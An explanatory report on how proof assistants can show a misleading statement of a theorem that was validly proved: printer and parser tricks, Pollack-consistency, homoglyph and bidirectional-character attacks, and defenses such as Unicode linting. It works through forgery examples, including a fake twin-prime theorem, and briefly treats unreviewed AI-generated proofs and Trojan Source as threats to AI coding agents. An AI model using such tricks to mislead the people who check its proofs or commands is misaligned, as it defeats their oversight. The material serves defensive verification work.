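# When a proof assistant displays a different theorem from the one it proved

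## How a checked theorem reaches its reader

People or machines write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks the proofs. Widely used proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. *QED at Large* (Ringer et al., 2020) surveys their use in software, where engineers have proved compilers and operating systems correct. Mathematicians use them for proofs that are too long for a referee to check. In each of these systems, a small component called the kernel decides whether a proof follows the rules of the logic. The designers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it and write independent versions of it.

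The kernel works on a data structure in memory, the internal term, but a person reads text. Components outside the kernel translate between the two. If the translation goes wrong, whether by accident or because someone arranged it, a reader can believe a theorem that nobody proved, even though the kernel made no mistake. The risk is greatest for someone who must judge a proof from a person or AI system they do not trust.

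### One theorem, from source text to screen

The path is easiest to follow with a very small theorem, written here in Lean:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The part before `:=` names and states the theorem. The part after it calls `decide`, which is a tactic, a program that constructs proofs. The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes what happens next.

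The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and reports an error if they do not fit the grammar in force at that line. It does not check that the reader has the same grammar in mind. Any command in a Lean file may add new syntax, which takes effect from the following command, so how Lean parses a line depends on every line above it and on every imported file.

The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language. It expands notation, so that `2 + 2` becomes an application of the function `HAdd.hAdd`. It also fills in whatever the author left out. For example, it treats 2 and 4 as natural numbers by default, because the source line doesn't state their type. It then looks up a type class instance, a registered definition that fixes what `+` means for that type. Finally, it runs the tactic. The elaborator stops with an error if it cannot complete the statement, but no component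 checks whether a completed statement matches what the author or the reader had in mind.

With a few technical details left out, the internal term for the statement looks like this:

```
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4))
```

A 2022 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the public record of the Lean community's discussions, shows the same kind of hidden detail behind the text `0 + x`. The three `Nat`s after `HAdd.hAdd` give the types of the left operand, the right operand and the result. The bracketed expression after them is the instance, which makes this addition the ordinary addition of natural numbers. Even this display was produced by a printer, with most of its abbreviations switched off, from a term stored as a tree in memory.

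The kernel receives the statement in this form together with a proof. For `four`, according to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, `decide` builds only the proof `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`, leaving the kernel to evaluate the test "2 + 2 = 4" and obtain `true`. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes the procedure for any theorem. The kernel confirms that the name is not already in use and that the statement is well formed. It then works out what the proof proves and tests whether that agrees with the statement, unfolding definitions where necessary. None of these steps checks whether a plus sign is the right notation for `HAdd.hAdd` or whether "natural numbers" is the right name for `Nat`.

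Notation, fonts and short names never reach the kernel. The parser and elaborator replace notation with the functions it stands for. A font affects only how an editor draws a character; the parser works with character codes, so two characters that look identical on screen remain different if their codes differ. After the command `open Foo`, an author may write `bar` for `Foo.bar`, and several definitions may share the short form, but the internal term holds the full name. The kernel identifies a variable, such as the *n* in "for every *n*", by a number that counts outward to the place where the variable was introduced. The term also stores the author's choice of letter, but only the printer uses it.

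To display a theorem, Lean's pretty-printer first converts the internal term back into syntax and then applies "unexpanders", small programs that replace an encoding with more readable notation, as described in *Extending Lean's Output* in the Lean Language Reference. This process removes much of what the elaborator added. In a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kenny Lau enters `3 + 4` and `HAdd.hAdd 3 4`, and Lean prints `3 + 4` for both. Users can register unexpanders for any function, and the kernel does not examine them. The setting `pp.all` turns the abbreviations off. Lean's documentation states that the output under this setting *should* read back as the same term, but this is a design goal that Lean does not check each time it prints.

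A reader can therefore choose between the source file and Lean's output. Reading the source file requires trusting that the parser and elaborator interpreted the text in its ordinary sense, while reading the output requires trusting the printer.

### Pollack's two questions

Robert Pollack, a computer scientist who worked on proof checkers, wrote *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) before most of today's systems took their current form. In the paper, which also appeared as a book chapter in 1998, he imagines receiving computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asks how they could justify belief in the theorem. He divides this problem in two.

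The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system, which a machine can check. A doubtful reader can run the proof through a checker short and simple enough to understand, or through several checkers by different authors.

The question "What theorem is it?" is whether the derived formula means what its author claims. No machine can answer this informal question, because the meaning the author intends exists only in people's understanding. A person answering it needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use in turn, and any assumptions left unproved. They can skip the lemmas and intermediate steps because the proof assistant has checked them. Pollack concludes that this is no harder than understanding the statement of a theorem in a journal.

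Robert Pollack argues that a trustworthy proof checker is of no help to people who do not understand how the characters they read correspond to the syntax tree the checker uses. He adds that discussions of proof checkers often overlook this by treating the kernel as the only critical part. He proposes an official syntax, simple and formally explained, that the system can both parse and print, even if it also offers a more convenient syntax for daily work. Freek Wiedijk later turned the concern into a testable requirement, Pollack-consistency.

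Answering Pollack's informal question thus takes two steps. A reader has to establish which formula the kernel accepted, and then judge whether that formula expresses the claim. Only the second step is beyond a machine. In the first, a program connects the text to the formula, and both are definite objects, so people can test, repair or attack this step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a minimal checker does nothing to protect the first step, and that Lean users' fondness for custom syntax makes it harder to protect.

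### Three ways to be wrong about a proved theorem

A **kernel fault** occurs when the kernel accepts something that is not a proof, which is an error in the answer to Pollack's formal question. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an example. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that halving even numbers and replacing each odd *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads eventually to 1. The file contained no gaps, but it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types defined using another type, such as a tree that holds a list of trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proof in a sound system, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language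 Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), add that the independent checker nanoda did not share the bug, although Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda.

A **misrepresented statement** is one whose displayed text suggests a different statement from the one proved. Suppose a Lean file registers an unexpander that prints multiplication with a plus sign. If the author proves 2 × 3 = 6, the kernel rightly accepts the proof, but Lean displays `2 + 3 = 6`. Any correct kernel would accept the same proof, so running more kernels would not reveal the mismatch. A reader can find it by checking which statement the kernel was given.

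A **misformalized statement** is displayed accurately but does not express the informal claim that people attach to it. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* reported on lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean. The author ran AFL, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, and found a denial-of-service flaw in the code that reads archives, which passed on a size from the file without validating it. The theorems did not cover that part of the library, although the proofs were correct and the displayed text was not misleading. Anyone who took "verified" to cover the whole library therefore believed more than the theorems established. Only someone who knows what the software or mathematics is supposed to do can notice such a gap.

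This report covers misrepresented statements. In practice a judge has to consider all three problems, because a bad submission is not labelled with the problem it has, and fixing one problem does not fix the others.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

A theorem may also rest on an axiom, which is a statement that a file declares without proof. The kernel checks that the axiom is well formed and then lets any later proof use it. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others. Lean's *Axioms* illustrates the danger with a two-line file that declares `False` as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom.

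Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, so they can continue with the rest of the file. The elaborator fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement. Lean warns when a theorem itself contains `sorry`, but the blue double check marks that its editor places beside a proved theorem still appear when the `sorry` is in an earlier result the theorem depends on.

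In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2019) mentions Rocq's counterpart, `Print Assumptions`. An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean should show at most three axioms, and any others need an explanation. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal when forming a quotient.

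*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the axiom list matters. It presents a proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, check marks included. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and records the result as an axiom. For one string-slicing function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` displayed a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers have since corrected the function.

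Such a file establishes that the theorem holds if the axioms do. The reader therefore has to read the list of axioms too, which is why Pollack grouped unproved assumptions with the statement and its definitions. He also observed that a formal proof is too large for anyone to compile the list by hand, so the reader must trust the tool that prints it.

### Honest and malicious submissions

How far that trust can go depends on who wrote the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes *honest* proof attempts from *malicious* ones. An honest attempt is meant to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in the tactics and other programs that build proofs, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or attacks the system itself. The manual classes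 unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The Lean Language Reference describes the blue check marks as sufficient for everyday work, provided the imported libraries were written honestly and introduce no unsound axioms. The marks certify the statement as elaborated under the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports, which an honest author has no reason to tamper with. The list of axioms a theorem depends on also reveals gaps in the earlier results it uses. Running lean4checker sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that a program added without checking. This still assumes that nobody has used Lean's extensibility to change how the statement reads.

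Tactics and commands are programs that run on the judge's computer while Lean processes the file. A malicious author can use them to alter the parser's rules, the printer, and even the code behind a command such as `#print axioms`. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that allowed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel to get any theorem accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) judged that the bug opened no new line of attack, because such a program already had more direct ways to do the same thing.

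When the submitter may be malicious, a judge cannot rely on anything Lean displays while it runs the submitted file, including the check marks and the list of axioms. For this case, the manual recommends writing the statement independently in a challenge file and using a separate tool, comparator, to match the submission against it.

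## What it takes for a printed theorem to be trusted

A judge who ignores everything Lean displays while it runs a hostile file still has to read some text eventually. Pollack's remedy was a syntax that a system can both parse and print. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) turned that idea into conditions that a proof assistant either meets or fails.

### Printing and parsing as functions

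The conditions concern two functions. *Print* takes an internal term and returns a string. *Parse*, which here includes elaboration, takes a string and returns a term, or fails if the string does not fit the grammar. Both functions depend on the definitions and notation in force at the time.

Printing and parsing are **well-behaved** if, for every term *t*,

parse(print(*t*)) = *t*

so that every round trip succeeds. The equation demands the same term and not merely an equivalent one: `2 + 2 = 4` may not come back as `4 = 2 + 2`. It follows that two different terms never share a printed form. If *t* and *u* both printed as the same string, parsing that string would have to return both of them, so *t* and *u* would be the same term. Two different texts may still stand for one term, as `HAdd.hAdd 3 4` and `3 + 4` do in Lean.

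**Pollack-consistency** asks for less. Take every theorem φ that the system can prove, print it, and parse the result. The system is Pollack-consistent if no contradiction follows from the statements that come back, which form the set

{ parse(print(φ)) : φ is a theorem }

As long as the kernel and its logic are sound, being well-behaved is the stronger condition. When every round trip succeeds, the set above is simply the set of theorems, and a sound system's theorems do not contradict each other. (If the kernel is unsound, perfect printing merely puts the contradiction on the screen.)

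Pollack-consistency does not guarantee that a printed term will read back as the original. A printer that displayed every theorem as `0 = 0` would be Pollack-consistent, though useless. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives a more realistic example. Isabelle allows polymorphic constants, which can take many different types. Suppose a term pairs two such constants, *c* and *d*, with the same type. If the printer writes only `(c, d)`, type inference assigns them independent types when Isabelle reads the text back. The resulting term is more general than the original, so the round trip has failed, but a contradiction need not follow.

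Pollack-consistency alone is too weak for someone judging a submission. Suppose a printer displays the theorem `0 = 0` as the statement of an unproved conjecture. If the conjecture is true, reading it back causes no contradiction, but anyone who trusts the display will wrongly believe that the conjecture has been proved. Well-behaved printing excludes this case, provided the parser reads the text of the conjecture in the usual way.

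Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, applied both conditions to an experimental version of HOL Light that lets users undo definitions. A user defines `X` as 0 and obtains the theorem `X = 0`. The user then undoes the definition, defines `X` as 1 and obtains `X = 1`. The system cannot take the old theorem back, because the user already holds it as a value in the programming language. If the kernel identified constants by name alone, the user could now combine the two theorems and prove 0 = 1. Wiedijk's kernel prevents this by making the definition part of each constant's identity. The old `X` and the new `X` count as different constants, and the kernel rejects the step that would combine them. The printer, however, writes only the name:

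```
|- X = 0
|- X = 1
```

The parser connects `X` with its current definition. When the two theorems are printed and parsed again, `X = 1` therefore keeps its meaning but `X = 0` does not, and the two parsed statements together imply 0 = 1. Wiedijk points out that the system is sound, but asks how much difference that makes in practice to someone looking at such a printout.

### A formula inside a variable name

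An example that Thomas Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, reports needs no change of definition. Hales is the mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, and then led Flyspeck, the project that formalized the proof. The example starts from a true statement:

```
∃n. t < n
```

In words, there is a number *n* greater than *t*. The theorem holds for any *t*, so the rules of the logic let anyone replace *t* with another variable of the same type. The trick is to choose a variable whose name is the seven-character string `n<0 ∧ 0`.

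Nobody could type such a variable in the ordinary way, because the parser would split the string into several symbols. But HOL Light users work directly in the programming language OCaml, where they can construct a term without using the parser. In the datatype that Wiedijk reproduces, a variable consists of a type and a string, which can contain any characters.

As a safeguard during substitution, if someone replaces *t* with a variable called `n`, the kernel renames the *n* in "there is an *n*". Otherwise, the new variable would wrongly refer to that *n*. But the kernel compares whole names, and `n<0 ∧ 0` is a different name from `n`, so the kernel renames nothing when that variable replaces *t*. The new theorem is as valid as the old one.

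The printer then writes the parts of the term from left to right. Apart from spacing, the display comes about as follows:

| Text on screen | What it is in the internal term | How a reader takes it |
|---|---|---|
| `∃n.` | the quantifier and its variable | "there is an *n* such that" |
| `n` | character 1 of the variable's name | the *n* just introduced |
| `<` | character 2 of the name | "is less than" |
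| `0` | character 3 of the name | the number zero |
| ` ∧ ` | characters 4 to 6 of the name, two of them spaces | "and" |
| `0` | character 7 of the name | the number zero |
| `<` | the less-than relation | "is less than" |
| `n` | the quantifier's variable | the *n* just introduced |

The whole line, `∃n. n<0 ∧ 0<n`, appears to state that some number is both less than and greater than zero, which is false. The internal term contains only one comparison, with no zero and no "and".

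The parser splits the characters as the reader does, so it returns a different term from the one the system printed. Printing and parsing are therefore not well-behaved. The system is also Pollack-inconsistent, because it can prove that no number is both below and above zero, which contradicts the statement the parser returned. Hales describes Pollack-consistency as avoiding even the appearance of inconsistency.

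A user would only name a variable `n<0 ∧ 0` deliberately, but honest users can run into the other two failures, the lost type and the outdated definition, without noticing.

### Swapping true and false

In February 2017 Ken Kubota, who wrote the small proof checker R0, described on the HOL and Isabelle mailing lists how R0 tests itself. It runs through all its proofs and prints them, then runs again with the printed output as input. It stops if a proof fails or if the two outputs differ. This extends the round trip from single formulas to entire proofs.

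Mark Adams, who wrote the prover HOL Zero with trustworthy display as one of its aims, welcomed this in a reply to Kubota. But he added that Pollack-consistency does not fully cover **faithfulness**. A system could be Pollack-consistent and still print "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", as long as it swapped them back when reading the text.

A short calculation shows why the round trip misses this. Let *s* be the operation that exchanges the constants true and false throughout a term. Applying *s* twice restores the original. The swapped printer, print′, applies *s* and then prints normally; the swapped parser, parse′, parses normally and then applies *s*. If the normal pair is well-behaved, then for every term *t*

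parse′(print′(*t*)) = *s*(parse(print(*s*(*t*)))) = *s*(*s*(*t*)) = *t*

The swapped pair is therefore well-behaved too, and with a sound kernel it is Pollack-consistent, but its display is still misleading. Every standard logic proves "false implies 0 = 1", because anything follows from a false assumption. The swapped printer displays this theorem as "true implies 0 = 1", and a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense will conclude that 0 = 1.

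Faithfulness requires printed text to have its ordinary meaning. The round trip is still needed, because a display can be clear to people even when the system cannot read it back. Pollack already knew of proof tools with unparseable syntax, which users entered with control keys and special editors. A judge needs both properties, because the round trip ensures that the text identifies one term and faithfulness ensures that the reader understands which one.

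No test inside the system can establish that it prints theorems faithfully. The system can print a term, parse the result and compare the two terms, but a printer and parser that both swap "true" and "false" pass this test just as a correct pair does. Telling the two pairs apart requires knowing that people use the word "true" for truth, and the program has only a string of four characters that its parser links to some constant. Proving a theorem about the printer would not settle the matter either, because readers would see that theorem through the same printer.

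A printed theorem has to be checked against something outside the proof assistant, either a reader's knowledge of what the text ought to mean or a description of the syntax that the reader has reason to trust. A reader would soon notice if the system displayed "false" as a theorem, but a swap of two similar, rarely used constants would be much harder to spot.

Kubota later reproduced Adams's case in R0 by changing definitions, without modifying the program. In R0, `T` abbreviates a formula stating that equality is equal to itself. Kubota's script saves this formula under another name, deletes the definitions of `T` and `F`, and then defines `F` as the formula that `T` had abbreviated. R0 prints the same formula as `T` before the change and as `F` after it.

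The script works only if the user starts R0 with a flag that permits the removal of definitions. Without the flag, R0 stops with an error if the standard definitions were loaded first. Kubota had added this restriction for faithfulness. It lets a reader check the standard definitions once and then rely on them, because no later file can give `T` or `F` a new meaning.

### Whether display belongs to the trusted part of a prover

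Developers and users have disagreed about how much this matters. One exchange took place on the Isabelle mailing list in September 2015, after a paper by Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu had shown how to derive a contradiction in Isabelle through circular type definitions. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, responded by rating several proof assistants in seven categories, including the size of the critical code, the safety of the programming language, the kernel and the checks on definitions, but none covered printing or parsing.

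The ratings followed what Makarius called the tradition of the LCF approach, named after a prover from the 1970s. In this design, theorems are a protected data type whose values only the kernel can create. People can then add any tools around the kernel without endangering soundness. On this view, a printer is another such tool, which may confuse a reader but cannot turn a falsehood into a theorem. The de Bruijn criterion, which Ringer and colleagues used to choose the systems in their survey, reflects the same priority. It requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small kernel can verify, but does not cover how the system displays them.

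The kernel-centred view also suits how people have mostly used these systems, which is to check their own proofs. Such users have nothing to gain from a deceptive variable name. Makarius observed that breakdowns had become very rare in real work. Wiedijk noted that the standard HOL Light was already Pollack-inconsistent and that apparently nobody had considered this a serious problem.

In the same thread as Makarius, Tjark Weber agreed that proof assistants had developed among users who typically act in good faith, but he saw this as a weakness. He wrote that if a stranger supplies an Isabelle file and says it proves Fermat's Last Theorem, no machine can decide whether it does. As with Lean, the file may contain programs, so nobody can trust what Isabelle appears to do while processing it. Weber expected good solutions once people considered the problem important enough.

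Adams asked Makarius whether the ratings should include pretty-printing, since in most systems a user could "create all sorts of confusing stuff by exploiting flaws". He also raised the possibility of a Trojan horse, in which a submitted file replaces the kernel or the printer with a doctored version.

A smaller disagreement in the thread shows how differently Makarius and Adams approached hostile users. Makarius had left aside `Obj.magic`, an OCaml function that bypasses the type system, because anyone can search the source for it. Adams replied that a disguised program could write a second file containing `Obj.magic` and then load it. Searching the source is therefore enough only if the author isn't trying to deceive the reader.

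Adams made the case more fully in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), which counts the parser and pretty-printer, along with the logic, as part of the "core system" that an auditor has to trust. His reasons to doubt a formalization include misread formulas as well as inconsistent axioms and unsound inference. He also thinks an auditor should assume nothing about a team's reputation.

His main example is Flyspeck, completed in 2014. Hales divided the main text of the Kepler proof into around 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each. About ten outside contributors had work accepted, and their scripts could contain anything as long as they added no axioms and proved the agreed lemma. The scripts were OCaml programs, many of which defined their own tools. Adams does not accuse any contributor of cheating, but the rules for accepting scripts did not protect the display. For the main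 text and one of the computer calculations, Adams gives this final theorem:

```
|- import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
     ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The printed theorem states that two assumptions, one about a classification of graphs and one about a set of inequalities, together imply the Kepler conjecture. It refers to the assumptions and the conjecture only by name, so a reader has to read all three definitions to understand it, and HOL Light displays those definitions with the same printer it used for the theorem.

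Putting the kernel first makes sense for people working on their own proofs, because a display fault leaves the theorem intact and a better printer can show it correctly later. But for a judge who has only the display to go by, a misleading printer does as much damage as a faulty kernel. The assumption of good faith has also become harder to defend since 2015, and Lean's manual now excludes unreviewed AI-generated proofs from it.

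People who agreed that the kernel must withstand a hostile user still disagreed about which tasks it should perform. In July 2017 Kubota posted an Isabelle file that "proves" 1 + 1 = 3 with Isabelle's version of `sorry`. The file then declares a type class that requires this equation, registers the natural numbers as an instance, and retrieves the equation from the class. A command written to detect `sorry` flags the original lemma but misses the retrieved copy. Kubota argued that the kernel should track such dependencies.

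He placed printing and parsing at a separate level, between the kernel and the question of whether a formal statement matches reality. He wrote that resistance to malicious users was desirable at this level too, but probably possible only in less interactive systems such as HOL Zero and R0. R0 has no language for writing tactics, and Kubota warned that formalizing larger proofs in it would be "quite exhausting".

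## Look-alike and invisible characters

A printed theorem can parse back to the theorem that was proved and still mislead readers if one of its characters looks like another. Computers store text as numbers called code points. The Unicode standard assigns these to characters, and people write them in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin capital P (U+0050) and the Greek capital rho (U+03A1) are **homoglyphs** because most fonts draw them alike. A parser distinguishes them by their code points, which a reader can't see in the printed theorem.

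Some code points are invisible. A zero-width space (U+200B) takes up no room, while a **bidirectional control character** changes the order in which software displays the text around it. Unicode includes bidirectional control characters because one line may mix English, which runs left to right, with Hebrew or Arabic, which run right to left. For example, U+202E forces the characters after it to run right to left until U+202C ends the effect. If a file contains the letters "abc" between these two characters, the screen shows "cba", but the parser still receives the letters in the order a, b, c.

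### Two definitions that look like "Prime"

Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, defines prime numbers under the name `Nat.Prime`. A submitter can add another definition whose last part begins with a Greek rho:

```
def Nat.Ρrime (p : Nat) : Prop := 1 < p

theorem twins (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Ρrime p ∧ Nat.Ρrime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨n + 2, by omega, by unfold Nat.Ρrime; omega,
    by unfold Nat.Ρrime; omega⟩
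```

The theorem reads like the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But the new definition requires only that a number be greater than 1, so the proof can use *n* + 2 every time.

| Last part of the name | Code points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Prime` | U+0050 U+0072 U+0069 U+006D U+0065 | prime, as Mathlib defines it |
| `Ρrime` | U+03A1 U+0072 U+0069 U+006D U+0065 | greater than 1 |

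The kernel is right to accept this proof, and the list of axioms looks normal. The printer reproduces the rho exactly and the parser reads it back as the same name, so the round trip succeeds. What fails is faithfulness. In this short file the odd definition is in plain view, but in a real submission it could be thousands of lines away, and a search for "Prime" typed on an ordinary keyboard would not find it. (A submitter who reuses exactly the same name leaves no odd character behind, and needs different checks.)

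Lean users have known about look-alike characters for years. In *What is going on?*, Lau (2020) posted a short proof as a puzzle for newcomers, mixing Greek and Latin capitals in its variable names. Kevin Buzzard replied that the red boxes around some of the characters revealed the trick. Shing Tak Lam then rewrote the puzzle with the Greek letter omicron in place of "o" and asked whether the red boxes were gone.

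### Trojan Source

The problem also affects ordinary programs. In 2021, *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, showed how to write code that a compiler and a human reviewer read differently. Compilers usually reject a control character in the middle of code, but they ignore the contents of comments and allow almost anything inside quoted text. A bidirectional control character in either place can still rearrange the rest of the line on screen. One of the paper's Python programs appears to take 50 from an account that holds 100. The word `return` looks like part of a comment but is actually a command, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. In other examples, a security check that looks like live code is actually inside a comment.

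Boucher and Anderson built working attacks in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity, but did not test a proof assistant. They also wrote programs with two functions that both appeared as `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н (U+041D). This worked in ten of the twelve languages, and only the Rust compiler gave a warning that explained the problem. Attacks using zero-width characters in function names mostly failed because nearly every compiler rejected the characters.

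Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson alerted 19 organizations, nine of which committed to a fix. The Rust compiler now stops with an error when it finds bidirectional controls, and the C compiler GCC warns about their misuse by default. The Java team decided that code editors should handle the problem. GitHub now displays a warning banner, and Visual Studio Code, the usual editor for Lean, marks both bidirectional controls and possible homoglyphs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists the attack among the threats to AI coding agents, because a person may approve an agent's command that differs from the one on screen.

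Lean's rules leave room for similar tricks. According to Lean's reference manual, a comment that starts with `--` continues to the next newline and may contain any character on the way. Leroy and Davis (2024), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, describe an attack on C that exploits such a rule. The character U+2028 starts a new line in many editors but not in C, so code that appears below a comment can still be part of it. A Lean version might look like this:

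```
def Special (n : Nat) : Prop := 1 < n -- excludes 0 and 1
  ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

If U+2028 separates the two lines, Lean treats the second as part of the comment. The reader sees a definition of prime numbers, but Lean records only "greater than 1".

### What each proof assistant accepts

The proof assistants differ widely in the characters they allow in names.

| System | Characters allowed in names | Examples of look-alikes |
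|---|---|---|
| Lean | Latin, Greek and Coptic letters, and letter-like symbols | Greek Ρ and Latin P |
| Rocq | letters from most of the world's scripts, and the non-breaking space | Cyrillic а and Latin a |
| Agda | almost any visible character, including mathematical symbols | Cyrillic а and Latin a; ∑ and Σ |
| HOL4 | Latin and Greek letters, and operators made of symbols | Greek ν and Latin v |
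| Isabelle | Latin letters, and named symbols for Greek and other letters | `\<nu>` and Latin v |
| Metamath | ASCII only | the digit 1 and the letter l |

Lean does not allow Cyrillic letters in ordinary names, but a name enclosed in « and » can contain any character except the closing mark. Its rules for notation are looser. In *Whitelist for Unicode?*, Baliuka (2024) found that Lean rejected the Japanese letter か in a name but accepted it as an addition sign. Baliuka also declared the Iranian rial sign as an infix operator, which is written between its operands. Because the sign belongs to right-to-left text, it can appear on screen after both numbers. In another test, the operator was a small arrow displayed above the preceding letter, so the expression looked like a vector *e* followed by 1, but Lean evaluated it as *e* + 1.

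**Rocq** has become more permissive over time about which characters names can contain. *Lexical conventions*, from an old Coq manual, allowed only ASCII letters, digits and three other characters. **Agda** is the most permissive. It treats `n<0∧0` as a single name, so a user can type the variable in Hales's example just by removing its spaces.

**HOL4** carries an added risk because it turns an unrecognized name into a variable without reporting an error. The HOL developers' FAQ describes this happening to ∉ when a user puts a dollar sign before it. A user can therefore type the true theorem `∃v. ν < v`, with a Greek ν (U+03BD) as the free variable, and it will look like a claim that some number is less than itself. HOL4 can turn off Unicode output and print its standard symbols in ASCII.

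**Isabelle** and **Metamath** avoid much of the problem by design. An Isabelle file stores ∀ as the ASCII text `\<forall>`, and the editor draws the symbol. Names can only use letters from a fixed list, which has no Greek capital rho or omicron. A reader can open the file in a plain text editor to see which symbol each shape stands for. Metamath allows only ASCII, even in comments. Its main library writes "for all *x* in ℕ" as `A. x e. NN`, and programs use a separate table to typeset these codes for web pages. Two codes could look the same on such a page, so a judge should read the source.

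**Normalization** converts different encodings of a character to a single form. Lean's manual mentions it only for line endings, and Rocq, Agda and HOL4 likewise compare names by their stored characters. Lean therefore treats the Kelvin sign (U+212A) and the letter K (U+004B) as different names, although Unicode defines them as equivalent. Leroy and Davis recommend a form called NFC, which would merge these two but not Greek rho and Latin P, which Unicode defines as different letters. A more aggressive form, NFKC, can merge characters that a writer means to keep distinct. Python uses NFKC, so it treats a bold italic 𝒓 and a plain r as the same variable. Leroy and Davis give a physics program in which 𝒓 is meant to be a vector and r its length, but the second assignment overwrites the first.

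### Checking the characters in a submission

A judge can start by listing the non-ASCII characters in every submitted file. This Python script reads a file as plain text, without running it, and prints the line number, code point and official name of each character:

```
import unicodedata

with open("Submission.lean", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    for number, line in enumerate(f, 1):
        for c in sorted(set(line)):
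            if ord(c) > 127:
                print(number, f"U+{ord(c):04X}",
                      unicodedata.name(c, "no name"))
```

For the theorem about twin primes, the script reports a GREEK CAPITAL LETTER RHO, along with harmless symbols such as ∃ and ∧. It also lists every invisible character outside ASCII, including bidirectional controls. But a long mathematical file produces thousands of entries, most of them harmless, and the script misses substitutions within ASCII, such as the digit 1 for the letter l.

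Unicode's data on look-alikes, or **confusables**, can narrow the search. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) defines a "skeleton" for any piece of text. To compute it, a program puts the characters in display order, splits accented letters into a letter and an accent, and removes invisible characters. It then replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes. Two names are confusable if their skeletons match, as those of `Ρrime` and `Prime` do.

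This test works only if the program compares the right names. Leroy and Davis note that the Rust compiler looks for confusable names within one package, so it can miss an imitation of a name from another library. A tool for judging proofs should compare each name in a submission with every name the submission imports, since a forger would most likely imitate a library definition.

Leroy and Davis also describe a check for words that mix alphabets. It flags `Ρrime`, because the same word could be written entirely in Latin letters, but allows Δt, because neither letter has a look-alike in the other's alphabet. A name written in only one alphabet passes, even if it looks like another name. For example, Python's guidance on Unicode lists four distinct names that look like `scope`, one of them entirely Cyrillic. Mathematicians often use single-letter names, which always pass because they cannot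 mix alphabets.

The confusables data also produces false alarms in mathematics. *Prohibit invisible characters in identifier names* (2016), a discussion among developers of the Swift language, points out that the data equates a bold Greek ν with v and a bold ρ with p. A physicist may want ρ for density and p for pressure in the same formula. Leroy and Davis accept that people in scientific computing may have to turn off some of the checks. They also recommend a separate warning for rare characters, because Unicode has examined these less thoroughly and the data has gaps.

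Mathlib uses a list of permitted characters instead. In 2024 Baliuka counted 610 different characters in the library and found zero-width characters in its documentation. Bolton Bailey replied that odd characters could not make Lean prove a contradiction, since the kernel checks every proof, but conceded that a definition might not mean what it appeared to mean. Johan Commelin wanted more justification for the check, because any automatic check could burden contributors.

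Mathlib adopted a check for unwanted Unicode characters in April 2026 through Baliuka's *feat(Tactic/Linter): lint unwanted unicode* (2026). While preparing it, Baliuka found a proof goal that Lean displayed wrongly because of a bidirectional control, U+202B. The check is part of Mathlib's linter, which enforces the library's style rules, and it covers both code and comments. According to Mathlib's documentation, the linter permits certain ASCII characters, characters with a typing shortcut in the Lean extension for Visual Studio Code, and a list of others that the library uses. It rejects all other characters, including bidirectional controls and "private use" characters, whose appearance Unicode leaves to each font. It also limits where contributors can put the invisible characters that switch a symbol between its text and emoji forms.

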